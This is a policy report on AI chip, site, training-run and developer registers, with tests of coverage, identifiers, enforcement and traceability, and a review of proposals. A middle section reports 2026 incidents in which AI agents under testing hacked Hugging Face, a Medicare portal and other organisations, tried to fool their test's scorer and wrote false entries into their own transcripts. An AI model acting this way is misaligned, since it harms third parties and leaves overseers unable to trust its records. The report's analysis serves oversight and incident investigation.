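# Registering AI chips and training clusters: coverage, identifiers and enforcement

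## What would be registered, and what an investigator needs

A register of AI hardware is an official record of the processors that companies use to train and run advanced AI systems, including who holds them and where they are. Researchers have proposed such registers since at least 2023, mostly to catch smugglers, check that states comply with a treaty, or help governments estimate how much computing power exists and who holds it. An investigator would instead use a register after an AI system has done harm, to find the machines it ran on and the people behind it. Whether the register would help depends on what it records and how the hardware gets from the factory to its eventual user.

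### From the factory to the tenant

An AI chip is a processor built for the many parallel calculations that AI requires, such as Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the H100's price at its release in 2022 as $34,000 and the power draw of a single chip at full load as around 1,000 watts. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

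A cluster is a large number of AI chips linked by a fast network so that they can work on one task. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more loosely, for any computing power that can be treated as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. In practice, builders put the parts in one place because distance slows the traffic between chips. One such site, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene data centre, will cost $32 billion and need as much electricity as the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

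Few firms can make AI chips. Designers such as Nvidia send their plans to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that produces nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply most of the special high-bandwidth memory, which TSMC joins to the processor in a single package. TSMC depends on machines that etch circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nearly every large AI company now has its own chip design or is considering one, but this has not eased the bottleneck. Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026) describes the newcomers competing for the same factories, memory and packaging, and quotes an analyst who estimates that a firm starting a design today would wait three years for chips. The main exception is Huawei, which lost access to TSMC through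 US export controls and has its Ascend chips made through a separate supply chain. These made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

Only a handful of factories make AI chips, so it would be convenient to register each chip as it leaves the factory. Sastry and colleagues think it would be very hard to build a secret factory for untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art.

The direct customers that Nvidia names in its annual filing for fiscal year 2026 include distributors, server manufacturers, system integrators, cloud companies and AI developers, and many of these pass the chips on. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan ultimately came from buyers in the United States and Europe. A registry that recorded only first sales would therefore list many chips under Taiwanese firms that had already shipped them to someone else.

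The last step is from the owner to the user. The owner of the chips may also own the building, or may rent space and power in someone else's (colocation). Either way, the owner often rents the chips to tenants, who use them remotely over a network. Most leading AI companies without a giant parent company rent chips this way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Its median estimates are that they were using about 1.7 million and 1.2 million H100-equivalents, respectively, at the end of 2025. The companies they rent from include Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

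There can be more links than that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public set of estimates, notes that Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents it to its own customers, and that outside investors jointly own some data centres through special-purpose companies. Ownership is much more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

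### The chip, the site, the training run and the developer

"Registering compute" can mean registering any of four things, and proposals often combine them.

The smallest unit that could be registered is the chip. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, whose author worked at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, describes a simple chip register. Manufacturers already give their chips unique numbers. The register would list each number with the chip's owner, and its keeper would update the entry whenever the chip changed owners, broke or was retired.

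A government could instead register the cluster or the site that houses it. Each entry would then record a location, an operator and a capacity, and would not need to list individual chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats data-centre and chip registers as separate tools, and suggests that a site might have to register once it draws more than one megawatt, or about 1,000 H100s.

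A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model. The Asterisk essay proposes that anyone with a large number of chips "preregister" such runs, stating what they plan to train, which safety measures are in place and which tests they will carry out on the result. The data centre might file its own report as a check on the developer's. This reporting doesn't require a list of chips, but a regulator who has one can ask a company with 50,000 chips and no declared runs what it is doing with them.

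Finally, a developer's entry would give the company's legal name, its responsible officers and perhaps its models, but would not list any hardware. A developer that rents all its hardware could therefore appear in this register without being on any list of owners.

### Keeping the record current

Sastry and colleagues propose tracking both the "flow and stock" of advanced chips. A flow record lists sales and transfers. A stock record lists what each holder has now. One can compute the stock from the flow, provided that every kind of change gets reported:

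stock at the end = stock at the start + chips acquired − chips sold − chips lost − chips scrapped

A hypothetical cloud company starts the year with 10,000 chips, buys 2,000, sells 1,500, scraps 300 and loses track of 20, which leaves it with 10,180. If the register receives only notices of sale, it will list 10,500, including the 320 that were scrapped or lost. This error grows every year, and it grows quickly because AI chips typically last three to six years, according to Epoch AI. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a register with mandatory reports of possession, transfer and decommissioning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares tracking chips throughout their lives to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material.

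Some of these reports are easier to trust than others. An auditor can check a sale by comparing the seller's report with the buyer's. But when a company moves chips between two of its own halls, loses them or scraps them, only the company knows. A holder that has secretly sold 300 chips to a forbidden buyer also has a motive to report them as lost or scrapped. A scrapping report is weak evidence without a recycler's certificate or the dead boards themselves.

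Existing estimates show some of what a flow record leaves out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they have been switched on, and makes no explicit allowance for retirements. Retirements hardly affect the world total, since sales have grown so fast that most chips are fairly new. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page also gives an estimate from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. This flow record shows which countries received the computing power but not who holds it.

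An investigator also needs to know who owned the chips when the harm happened. That may have been months ago, and the chips may have changed hands since. If the registry's keeper overwrites the entry at each transfer, the record will show only the current owner. Recording each transfer with its date lets the investigator trace ownership back to the time of the harm.

### What the investigator asks

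After an incident, an investigator needs to find out which machines ran the system, where they are, who owned them, who was using them, and what they ran.

Consider a hypothetical case in which an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out long tasks on its own, breaks into the network of a chain of clinics in Portugal and copies patient records. Technicians trace the traffic to an internet address at a data centre in Norway. A landlord runs the building, and a cloud company owns 4,000 H100s inside it. On the night of the break-in, the cloud company had rented 16 of them to a reseller, which had rented them to a customer that used a shell company to hide its identity. The customer had not trained any models. The agent ran on one that a developer in a third country had built a year earlier and published for anyone to download.

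| Question | Chip register | Site register | Training-run register | Developer register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which machines? | Only if someone supplies a serial number | Narrows the search to a building | No | No |
| Where are they? | Yes, if the owner reported the last move | Yes | No, only where the model was trained | No |
| Who owned them? | The cloud company | The landlord, and the cloud company if the form asks | No | No |
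| Who was using them? | No | No | No | No |
| What did they run? | No | No | Background on the model, once someone has identified it | The developer's name, once someone has identified the model |

The chip register is hard to use here, even though it looks like the strongest column, because it lists serial numbers and the technicians have an internet address. Someone at the data centre has to work out which server was using that address at that hour, and which chips were in it. By then the cloud company has already identified itself as the owner, so the register can only confirm this. The register would be more useful if the company denied involvement or had gone out of business, or if the police had seized an unlabelled rack and wanted to trace it.

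No register in the table identifies the user. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that location and ownership reveal only so much about use, because owners rent out most of this capacity. They propose adding know-your-customer checks, in which a provider establishes who its customer is and who controls that customer, along with reports of large-scale use. They also suggest that after an incident, if someone can attribute an output to a particular model, regulators could go to the computing provider, shut the system down and find out who deployed it. The whole procedure depends on that attribution. They compare the procedure with action against illegal websites, whose operators stay anonymous while the authorities switch off the servers. The comparison is reasonable, but switching off a server does not identify its user.

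The operator and the tenant hold the evidence of what the machines ran. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they know how much computing each customer bought. Network traffic patterns can help distinguish training a model from running a finished one. The chip itself processes only very low-level instructions, and nobody could easily tell from these that an agent was attacking a clinic. Logs of the agent's actions would show whether it was, if the customer or the provider kept them.

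The example involves only 16 chips, which happened to be inside a large registered building. If the customer had bought them second-hand and put them in a rented office, a one-megawatt threshold would have missed them. Sastry and colleagues accept that individual copies of a model can run on so little hardware that finding the computers becomes extremely difficult.

### Registers for other purposes

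Much of the case for registering chips concerns other problems, and the arguments do not carry over automatically.

Export enforcement is about diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user other than the one the exporting government approved. An officer wants to know whether a particular chip is still in Malaysia, for example, because a wrong location is itself the offence, or at least good evidence of one. The officer may not need to know who rented the chip on a given day. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, follows this logic. It would require chipmakers to track location and to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A separate bill covers renting chips abroad.

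A treaty inspector cares about totals, and above all about hidden stockpiles. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* makes a good argument for registers here. A developer who spreads a training run over many small sites to avoid notice loses efficiency and so needs more chips. If the register covers most of the world's chips, getting that many unregistered ones would take large-scale smuggling or a chip factory. The argument depends on forbidden training needing many chips, so it doesn't apply to someone hiding 16.

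Planning requires even less precision. An estimate is enough for a ministry that wants to forecast electricity demand or compare its country with others, and public estimates already exist.

The purposes can also conflict. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that states identify stockpiles of chips now, limit direct sales to small buyers and steer those buyers towards renting over the network, so that states can still restrain AI development later. Chips in a few large data centres are easier to count, but small owners who become tenants disappear from the list of owners, leaving an investigator with more people to look for behind each entry. Adding tenants to the register would fix that but create risks. Sastry and colleagues worry that oppressive governments could misuse even a list of chips, and that spies could target detailed reports of who computes what.

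### Four tests

Coverage is the share of the relevant hardware that the register contains. A government could register most of the computing power with the cooperation of five companies. The rest would be harder to register and is probably more interesting, because the people who stay out of a register are not a random sample. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, a wide range that reflects how little is known about this hardware. Even large buildings are difficult to list from outside. Epoch AI's open database of AI data centres covered an estimated 46% of deployed capacity in December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

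An entry is also only as reliable as the identifier that ties it to a physical chip. That identifier could be a printed serial number, a number in the chip's firmware or a secret key inside the chip. The Asterisk essay describes the existing numbers as relatively hard to remove. Writing a year later, Sastry and colleagues still consider it an open question how to add a unique physical identifier cheaply without damaging the chip.

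Enforcement depends on what a holder risks by not registering or by lying, and on whether anyone checks. A fine that would ruin a university laboratory may be too small to matter to a company with a billion dollars' worth of chips.

The fourth test is whether an investigator can trace an incident to the hardware used, and the hardware to a person. A register could pass the other three tests and still fail this one. In the Norwegian case, that tracing depends on a log matching an internet address to a server at a certain hour, a rental contract, and whatever the reseller recorded about its customer.

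## The AI incidents of 2026: would a register have helped?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Much as in the Norwegian example, Hugging Face at first had logs showing what the agents were doing but could not tell whose they were. They belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack and did not know that some of them were attacking another company. The case is unusually well documented because Hugging Face, OpenAI and a group of outside researchers all published accounts.

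### From the attack to a name

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dating from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. These figures come from the company's technical timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length. The agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It said it had informed law enforcement, but it could not name an attacker and did not know which model had driven the agents. The model could have been a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It switched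 to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and finished in hours what it thought would usually take days.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network, and staff traced it to a hacking test. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to its own intrusion. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the hostname of an OpenAI server. In its technical report, OpenAI cites the credentials, the account and the hostname as the evidence that linked the two investigations. OpenAI (2026) announced its responsibility on 21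 July, eight days after the attack ended.

None of the three matches involved a chip. A chip register would not have helped Hugging Face on 16 July because the company had no serial number to look up. Tracing the traffic would not have produced the right one either, because the agents had relayed their attack through a container, a walled-off software environment, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had set up for its own purposes. An investigator who followed the traffic would have reached Modal, and then the customer, who was also a victim. If a register had covered the hardware there, it would have listed an owner who had nothing to do with the attack. Hugging Face made progress by retrieving some of the agents' logs from that container and matching them to its own.

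This problem would come up even without a relay. An agent generally uses AI chips to run the model, which decides what to do next, and a separate server, which may not contain any AI chips, to carry out the commands. The victim sees traffic from the server, and only the operator's internal records connect the server to the chips. The Norwegian example was easier because it put the chips and the server in the same place.

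OpenAI could have made the connection much sooner. On 27 June its monitoring had flagged related activity, and responders had traced it to the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal server. They took it offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI now claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's estimate of its own new product, but it is at least plausible because the agents discussed what they were doing so openly. OpenAI already had the logs and knew where its hardware was, so the delay came from failing to connect the information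 it had.

### Slower cases

The Australian case took months to reach the government. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office found out on 19 September.

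The incident therefore went unrecorded for up to 54 days. OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 more days before telling anyone in Australia, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI attributed its part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have passed on partial information sooner. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wants investigators to find out why the government's systems didn't detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

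A chip register probably would not have helped at any point in this story. No Australian official knew there was anything to investigate before 10 September, and after that they had an email from the company responsible, so they did not need a register to identify it.

Anthropic was faster once it started looking. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, it began reviewing transcripts of its own hacking tests and stopped all such tests. It had identified three incidents by 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. On 30 July it publicly disclosed that its models had hacked into all three organisations. Two of them had not noticed, according to Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. Anthropic took only a day to find the incidents, so they seem to have gone undetected mainly because nobody had looked.

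In another case, OpenAI agents took over pages of a German wiki and used them as a message board. They started writing on 24 May, and a moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting the messages. On 21 June, according to SiliconANGLE, visitors from addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki the way a person would. The agents stopped editing the next day. This suggests that someone at OpenAI had found the problem, although the timing could be a coincidence. OpenAI did not publicly confirm the incident until September. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* mentions a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

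An existing register of internet addresses, not chips, could have helped the moderator here. Regional internet registries publish which organisation holds each block of addresses, so anyone with the wiki's access logs could have looked up who held the June visitors' addresses.

| Incident | When agents were active | When the company knew | When it told those affected or the public | Main cause of delay |
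|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | OpenAI did not connect its own alerts |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late detection, then late disclosure |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Before 24 July | 24 July | 27 July | Late review of transcripts |
| German wiki | 24 May to 22 June | Possibly 21 June | September, publicly | Late disclosure |

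In every row the operator was a large company that kept records of what its agents did. A chip register would have added the locations of some data centres and the names of the cloud companies that own the chips. It might not have listed OpenAI, which rents most of its hardware.

A register might have been more useful for checking the clean-up. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down everything that used the family of models behind the Hugging Face attack. They later found another version still running, and shut it down on 29 July. To check such a claim, an inspector would need a list of all the machines the company used. A register that recorded tenants could supply much of that list, but the inspector would still have to find out what each machine was running.

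### Workload logs and incident reports

To find out what the agents had done and why, investigators needed workload logs, which are records of which model ran, who started it, what it was asked to do and what it did. The fullest public account based on such logs is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). For it, two employees of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another and that about 700 of these had joined the attack.

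The victim would have found it very hard to get these numbers. The 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered were spread over about 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds. A handful of agents could keep that up, so Hugging Face could not tell from the log whether the attacker had a large cluster or a few machines.

The transcripts also changed the account of why the agents attacked. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack.

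These logs were incomplete and not fully reliable. They gave approximate start and end times for each transcript but no times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed those times and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved. They estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had produced while experimenting with ways to disguise their actions. The false entries the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out that agents had altered other records without leaving a trace. There was also too much text for the researchers to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while.

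The investigation also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The researchers stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in the drafting. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has counted 44 cases of agents escaping from tests, faking results or doing things their users did not want.

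This dependence on goodwill is the best argument for a register to come out of the 2026 incidents. A government could consult its own register without asking the company under investigation. If OpenAI had refused to cooperate, officials could have used a list of sites and tenants to decide where to send an order to preserve evidence. The order would help only if someone at the site had kept logs, which hardware registers do not usually require.

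Keeping logs isn't enough either, since someone has to search them. According to Information Age, OpenAI is using about 7,000 processors to search around 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It has notified more than 100 organisations so far.

A duty to report incidents would address a different delay, the time between a company learning of an incident and telling those affected. No US law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune (2026). Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. If Australia had had a similar rule and the 15 days had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks before it sent its email. The rule would not have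 shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach.

It is also unclear what counts as an incident. The Next Web points out that the EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents doesn't clearly fit either category. Until recently, OpenAI had treated misalignment, meaning AI systems acting in ways that people did not intend, largely as a subject for research publications. Australia is considering mandatory reports of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome them.

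Even a full set of logs might not identify a responsible person. Schneier asks why the US authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. An Australian taskforce is considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime. Prosecutors in such a case would probably want to know who approved the tests, who saw the alert of 27 June and why the on-call staff let the tests continue. They would find the answers in emails, meeting notes and interviews. A register of developers, unlike a list of chips, could at least give them the names of the company's responsible officers.

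### When nobody comes forward

All these operators eventually identified themselves, but investigators may still need hardware records in other cases, since a criminal group would not have emailed Services Australia. Hugging Face's position on 16 July is a better guide to the harder cases. It had thousands of logged actions, but it did not know who the attacker was and had no reason to expect them to come forward.

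If the attacker had used a commercial model over the internet, the developer would have had a record of the attacker's account and payment method, and perhaps a transcript. The investigator would have had to work out which developer to ask. Finding the chips would not have helped much, because they would have been serving many other customers at the same time.

Open-weight and stolen models are harder to trace because the developer has no record of what other people's copies do. A thief copies a file without moving any hardware, so a chip register would show no change. The evidence available to an investigator then depends on where the copy runs.

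Rented chips are the easiest to trace because regulators can go to the provider, as Sastry and colleagues suggest. An investigator could use a register to find out which company owns the chips at a given site, but that company's name is often already on the building or in the public record of internet addresses.

The register might list the last lawful holder of a smuggled chip, which could help police trace seized machines by serial number, as they do with recovered guns. It would probably not list the current holder, who has a strong reason not to register.

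Consumer chips, such as the graphics cards in gaming computers, would probably not be in the register. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure claimed that GLM-5.2 would run on four of Nvidia's desktop Spark machines. A reader's comment is weak evidence, and running a model for log analysis is easier than running hundreds of copies at once. But if the claim is roughly right, an individual could run a capable model at home on hardware that no proposed threshold would cover.

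In these cases a register might be most useful as a contact list. Suppose that Hugging Face had found the relay but nothing that pointed to OpenAI. The authorities could have asked every registered data centre and cloud company to search its connection logs for traffic to that relay during five days in July. They could send this request in an afternoon if they already had a good list. Otherwise they would have to compile one first, while providers routinely deleted old logs. The list would need operators' names and current contact details, but not chip serial numbers.

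### An invented calculation

The following numbers are invented, but they show how the steps of a trace combine. Suppose that the evidence from an incident leads to a particular site half the time. The register includes 80% of such sites, the identifier on the entry is right 95% of the time, and records at the site name the user 60% of the time. The investigator needs all four, so the chance of a successful trace is:

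0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.23

The table shows what happens when one of the numbers improves and the others stay the same.

| Change | Chance of a trace |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23 |
| The identifier is always right | 0.24 |
| The register includes every site | 0.29 |
| Records name the user 90% of the time | 0.34 |
| Evidence leads to a site 75% of the time | 0.34 |

The last two changes, better user records and better evidence about the site, help most, but neither is an improvement to a chip register. The user records come from the providers, and the evidence about the site comes mostly from network logs. Full coverage would be expensive and perhaps impossible, and it raises the chance by only about six percentage points.

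Multiplying the four numbers assumes that they are independent, for example that an unregistered site is as likely to have good user records as a registered one. But someone who wants to hide will probably relay the traffic, stay out of the register and rent under a false name, so the same incidents will tend to fail at several steps.

Suppose half of all incidents come from open operators, such as companies that made a mistake, and half from operators who are hiding. The figures below have the same averages as before.

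| | Evidence leads to a site | Register includes the site | Identifier is right | Records name the user | Chance of a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open operators | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| Hidden operators | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The average chance of a trace is 0.36, higher than under the assumption of independence, but nearly all the successful traces are of open operators. The register finds only about one hidden operator in thirty.

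Many of those successes would have happened without the register, so its value is the number of users it identifies whom investigators would otherwise have missed. Suppose that other evidence, including confessions, would identify 95% of the open operators and 10% of the hidden ones. If this evidence fails independently of the register within each group, the register adds 0.68 × 0.05, or about 0.03, for open operators, and 0.03 × 0.9, also about 0.03, for hidden ones. That is about three extra cases solved in every hundred. Even this is probably too high, because both routes rely on the same network logs and customer records, and when those are missing, both are likely to fail.

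## Proposals for a register of AI chips

Researchers designed most of the proposed chip registers to verify treaties or catch smugglers, and their choice of who must report and who can be trusted with the list reflects those purposes.

### The designs

Several later proposals build on Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit wanted governments to be able to check whether anyone was breaking an agreed limit on large training runs. An inspector would pick chips at random and read each chip's log of its own activity, which requires a list of all the chips. Shavit calls this list a chip-owner directory, and an international consortium of governments would keep it. The record would start at the factory, where cameras on key machines could confirm how many chips were made, and would follow the silicon through cutting and packaging. If anything went missing, the most recent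 holder would be responsible. Once a chip reached its final owner, the consortium would record its unique number under the owner's name, and the entry would need updating whenever someone resold or damaged the chip.

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposes a smaller register that one agency could run. It would cover only chips exported under US controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces those controls, would keep it. BIS would approve most exports by default but require owners to report when they resell, lose or destroy chips. Every two weeks, BIS would pick chips at random from the register and tell their owners to post them to one of 30 US commercial offices around the world, by a deadline that a chip in China could not easily meet. Staff would check each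 chip's number, look for tampering and return the chip within a day or two. Operators would have to remove working chips for these inspections, but they already replace broken ones routinely, and CNAS estimates that ordinary failures cause 10 to 100 times as many swaps as the inspections would.

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues returned to the idea of an international register. Producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers to a ledger, which auditors would use to determine who was liable when a chip went missing. The paper leaves open who would keep the ledger, and its authors disagree about which of the mechanisms they describe would be desirable.

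*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Convergence Analysis, 2024) examines how the United States could impose a register. Makers would register the chips they produce with BIS, and holders would report transfers to it. The president could order this without Congress, but would normally need Congress to fund it. Convergence Analysis also considered requiring security features on the chips, but concluded that these would be difficult to build and that users could probably bypass them.

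Two later surveys rate how soon a register could be ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a register in which owners or data-centre operators report each chip's location and owner to a central regulator, and rates it as highly feasible within a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, rates a register as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

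These ratings differ less than they seem to. A regulator could probably build a database of owners' declarations in a year, but the 2026 survey describes a more ambitious register, with a unique identifier on every advanced chip and a record of its whole life. The survey also notes that one promising way of fingerprinting chips still needs research. Neither rating is a prediction that governments will agree to a register, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explicitly assumes substantial political will.

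*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes the smallest starting point. The United States and its allies could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would add random audits in a second phase and security features on the chips in a third. Eventually, the participating states could withhold advanced chips from countries that stayed out of an international AI agency.

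Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose collecting much more information. Chipmakers would report production and sales to one international register, and a second database would hold each chip's serial number, ownership history, location and declared use. The system is meant to let governments halt large training runs, so the proposed penalties are severe. Authorities could seize unregistered chips and might restrict the electricity or internet connection of companies that refused to comply.

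| Proposal | What it records | Who reports | Who keeps it | How anyone checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | The owner of each chip | Everyone in the chain from factory to owner | International consortium | Factory monitoring and random checks |
| CNAS | Exported chips and their owners | Exporters and owners | BIS | Random inspections at short notice |
| Sastry and colleagues | Transfers of advanced chips | Producers, sellers and resellers | Left open | Audits of the ledger |
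| Convergence Analysis | Production and transfers | Makers and holders | BIS | Threat of losing access to US supply chains |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Owner and location | Owners or data-centre operators | Central regulator | Site inspections and cameras |
| Belfield | Transfers from factory to destruction | Six companies at first | The United States and its allies | Random audits |
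| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Production, ownership history, location and declared use | Makers and holders | New international body | Third-party audits and surprise inspections |

The last of these would help an investigator most, because it keeps past owners on record. The declared use would probably add little. In the Norwegian example, the cloud company would have declared that it rents chips to customers, which is true but doesn't identify the customer.

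### Why coverage could be good

AI chips would be easier to register than guns or cars because very few companies make them. Belfield compares chips with the goods that nuclear exporters control, which each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the chip supply chain have only one. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories in 2023 that could make efficient chips for AI training. The buyers are also easier to deal with than the general public. AI chips are expensive and need a lot of power and cooling, so most go to data-centre operators, who already have to keep track of their equipment.

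A chip could still go unregistered from the start. Such "ghost chips" are named after ghost guns, privately made firearms with no serial number. Sastry and colleagues consider two possible sources, a secret factory and a known factory that makes more chips than it reports. They think both are unlikely, and suggest two ways to detect underreporting. Inspectors could attach instruments to the production machines or compare a factory's declared output with its purchases of materials. A factory that processed enough silicon for 1,000 chips for every 900 it declared would have to explain the difference.

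These checks need access to the factories, most of which are outside the United States. BIS does not have this access now. For example, a current export rule makes exporters certify that their sales to China will not take factory capacity away from American customers. According to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis by the US policy institute IAPS, BIS cannot check this without the factories' order books and internal communications. A chip register would need similar records, so it would depend on TSMC's cooperation and probably on the Taiwanese government's.

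Reports from Belfield's six companies would give a good picture of the total number of chips and of who holds the most. TSMC could report how many chips it made, and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could report what they own. Most other chips would appear only in Nvidia's sales reports, which often list a server maker as the buyer even though it has already passed the chips on.

This less precise part of the register would be large. Five companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power, but one of them, Oracle, is not among the six that report their holdings. Companies that do not report would therefore hold more than 29%.

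### Chips that would be missing

Any register that starts now has to deal with the chips that people already own. CNAS estimated in 2023 that about 1 million chips exported under US controls were in use around the world. The total is now far larger. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million AI chips had been shipped by late 2025, though somewhat fewer would still be installed because some have failed or been retired.

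If a register opened in January 2027 and recorded only new chips, some unregistered chips would still be running at the end of 2032, since AI chips typically last three to six years. These would matter less over time for training the most advanced models, because developers do that on the latest hardware. But existing models run well on older chips, and an attacker who needs only 16 of them has no reason to buy new ones.

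*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes declarations and inspections for existing chips. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. The paper favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because better methods of distributed training could let many small sites work as one. Inspectors would probably find nearly everything at large commercial sites. But they would have little to compare a first declaration with, so an owner could hide chips by leaving them out. Old sales records from Nvidia and its distributors would be a useful check, at least for chips that have not changed hands several times.

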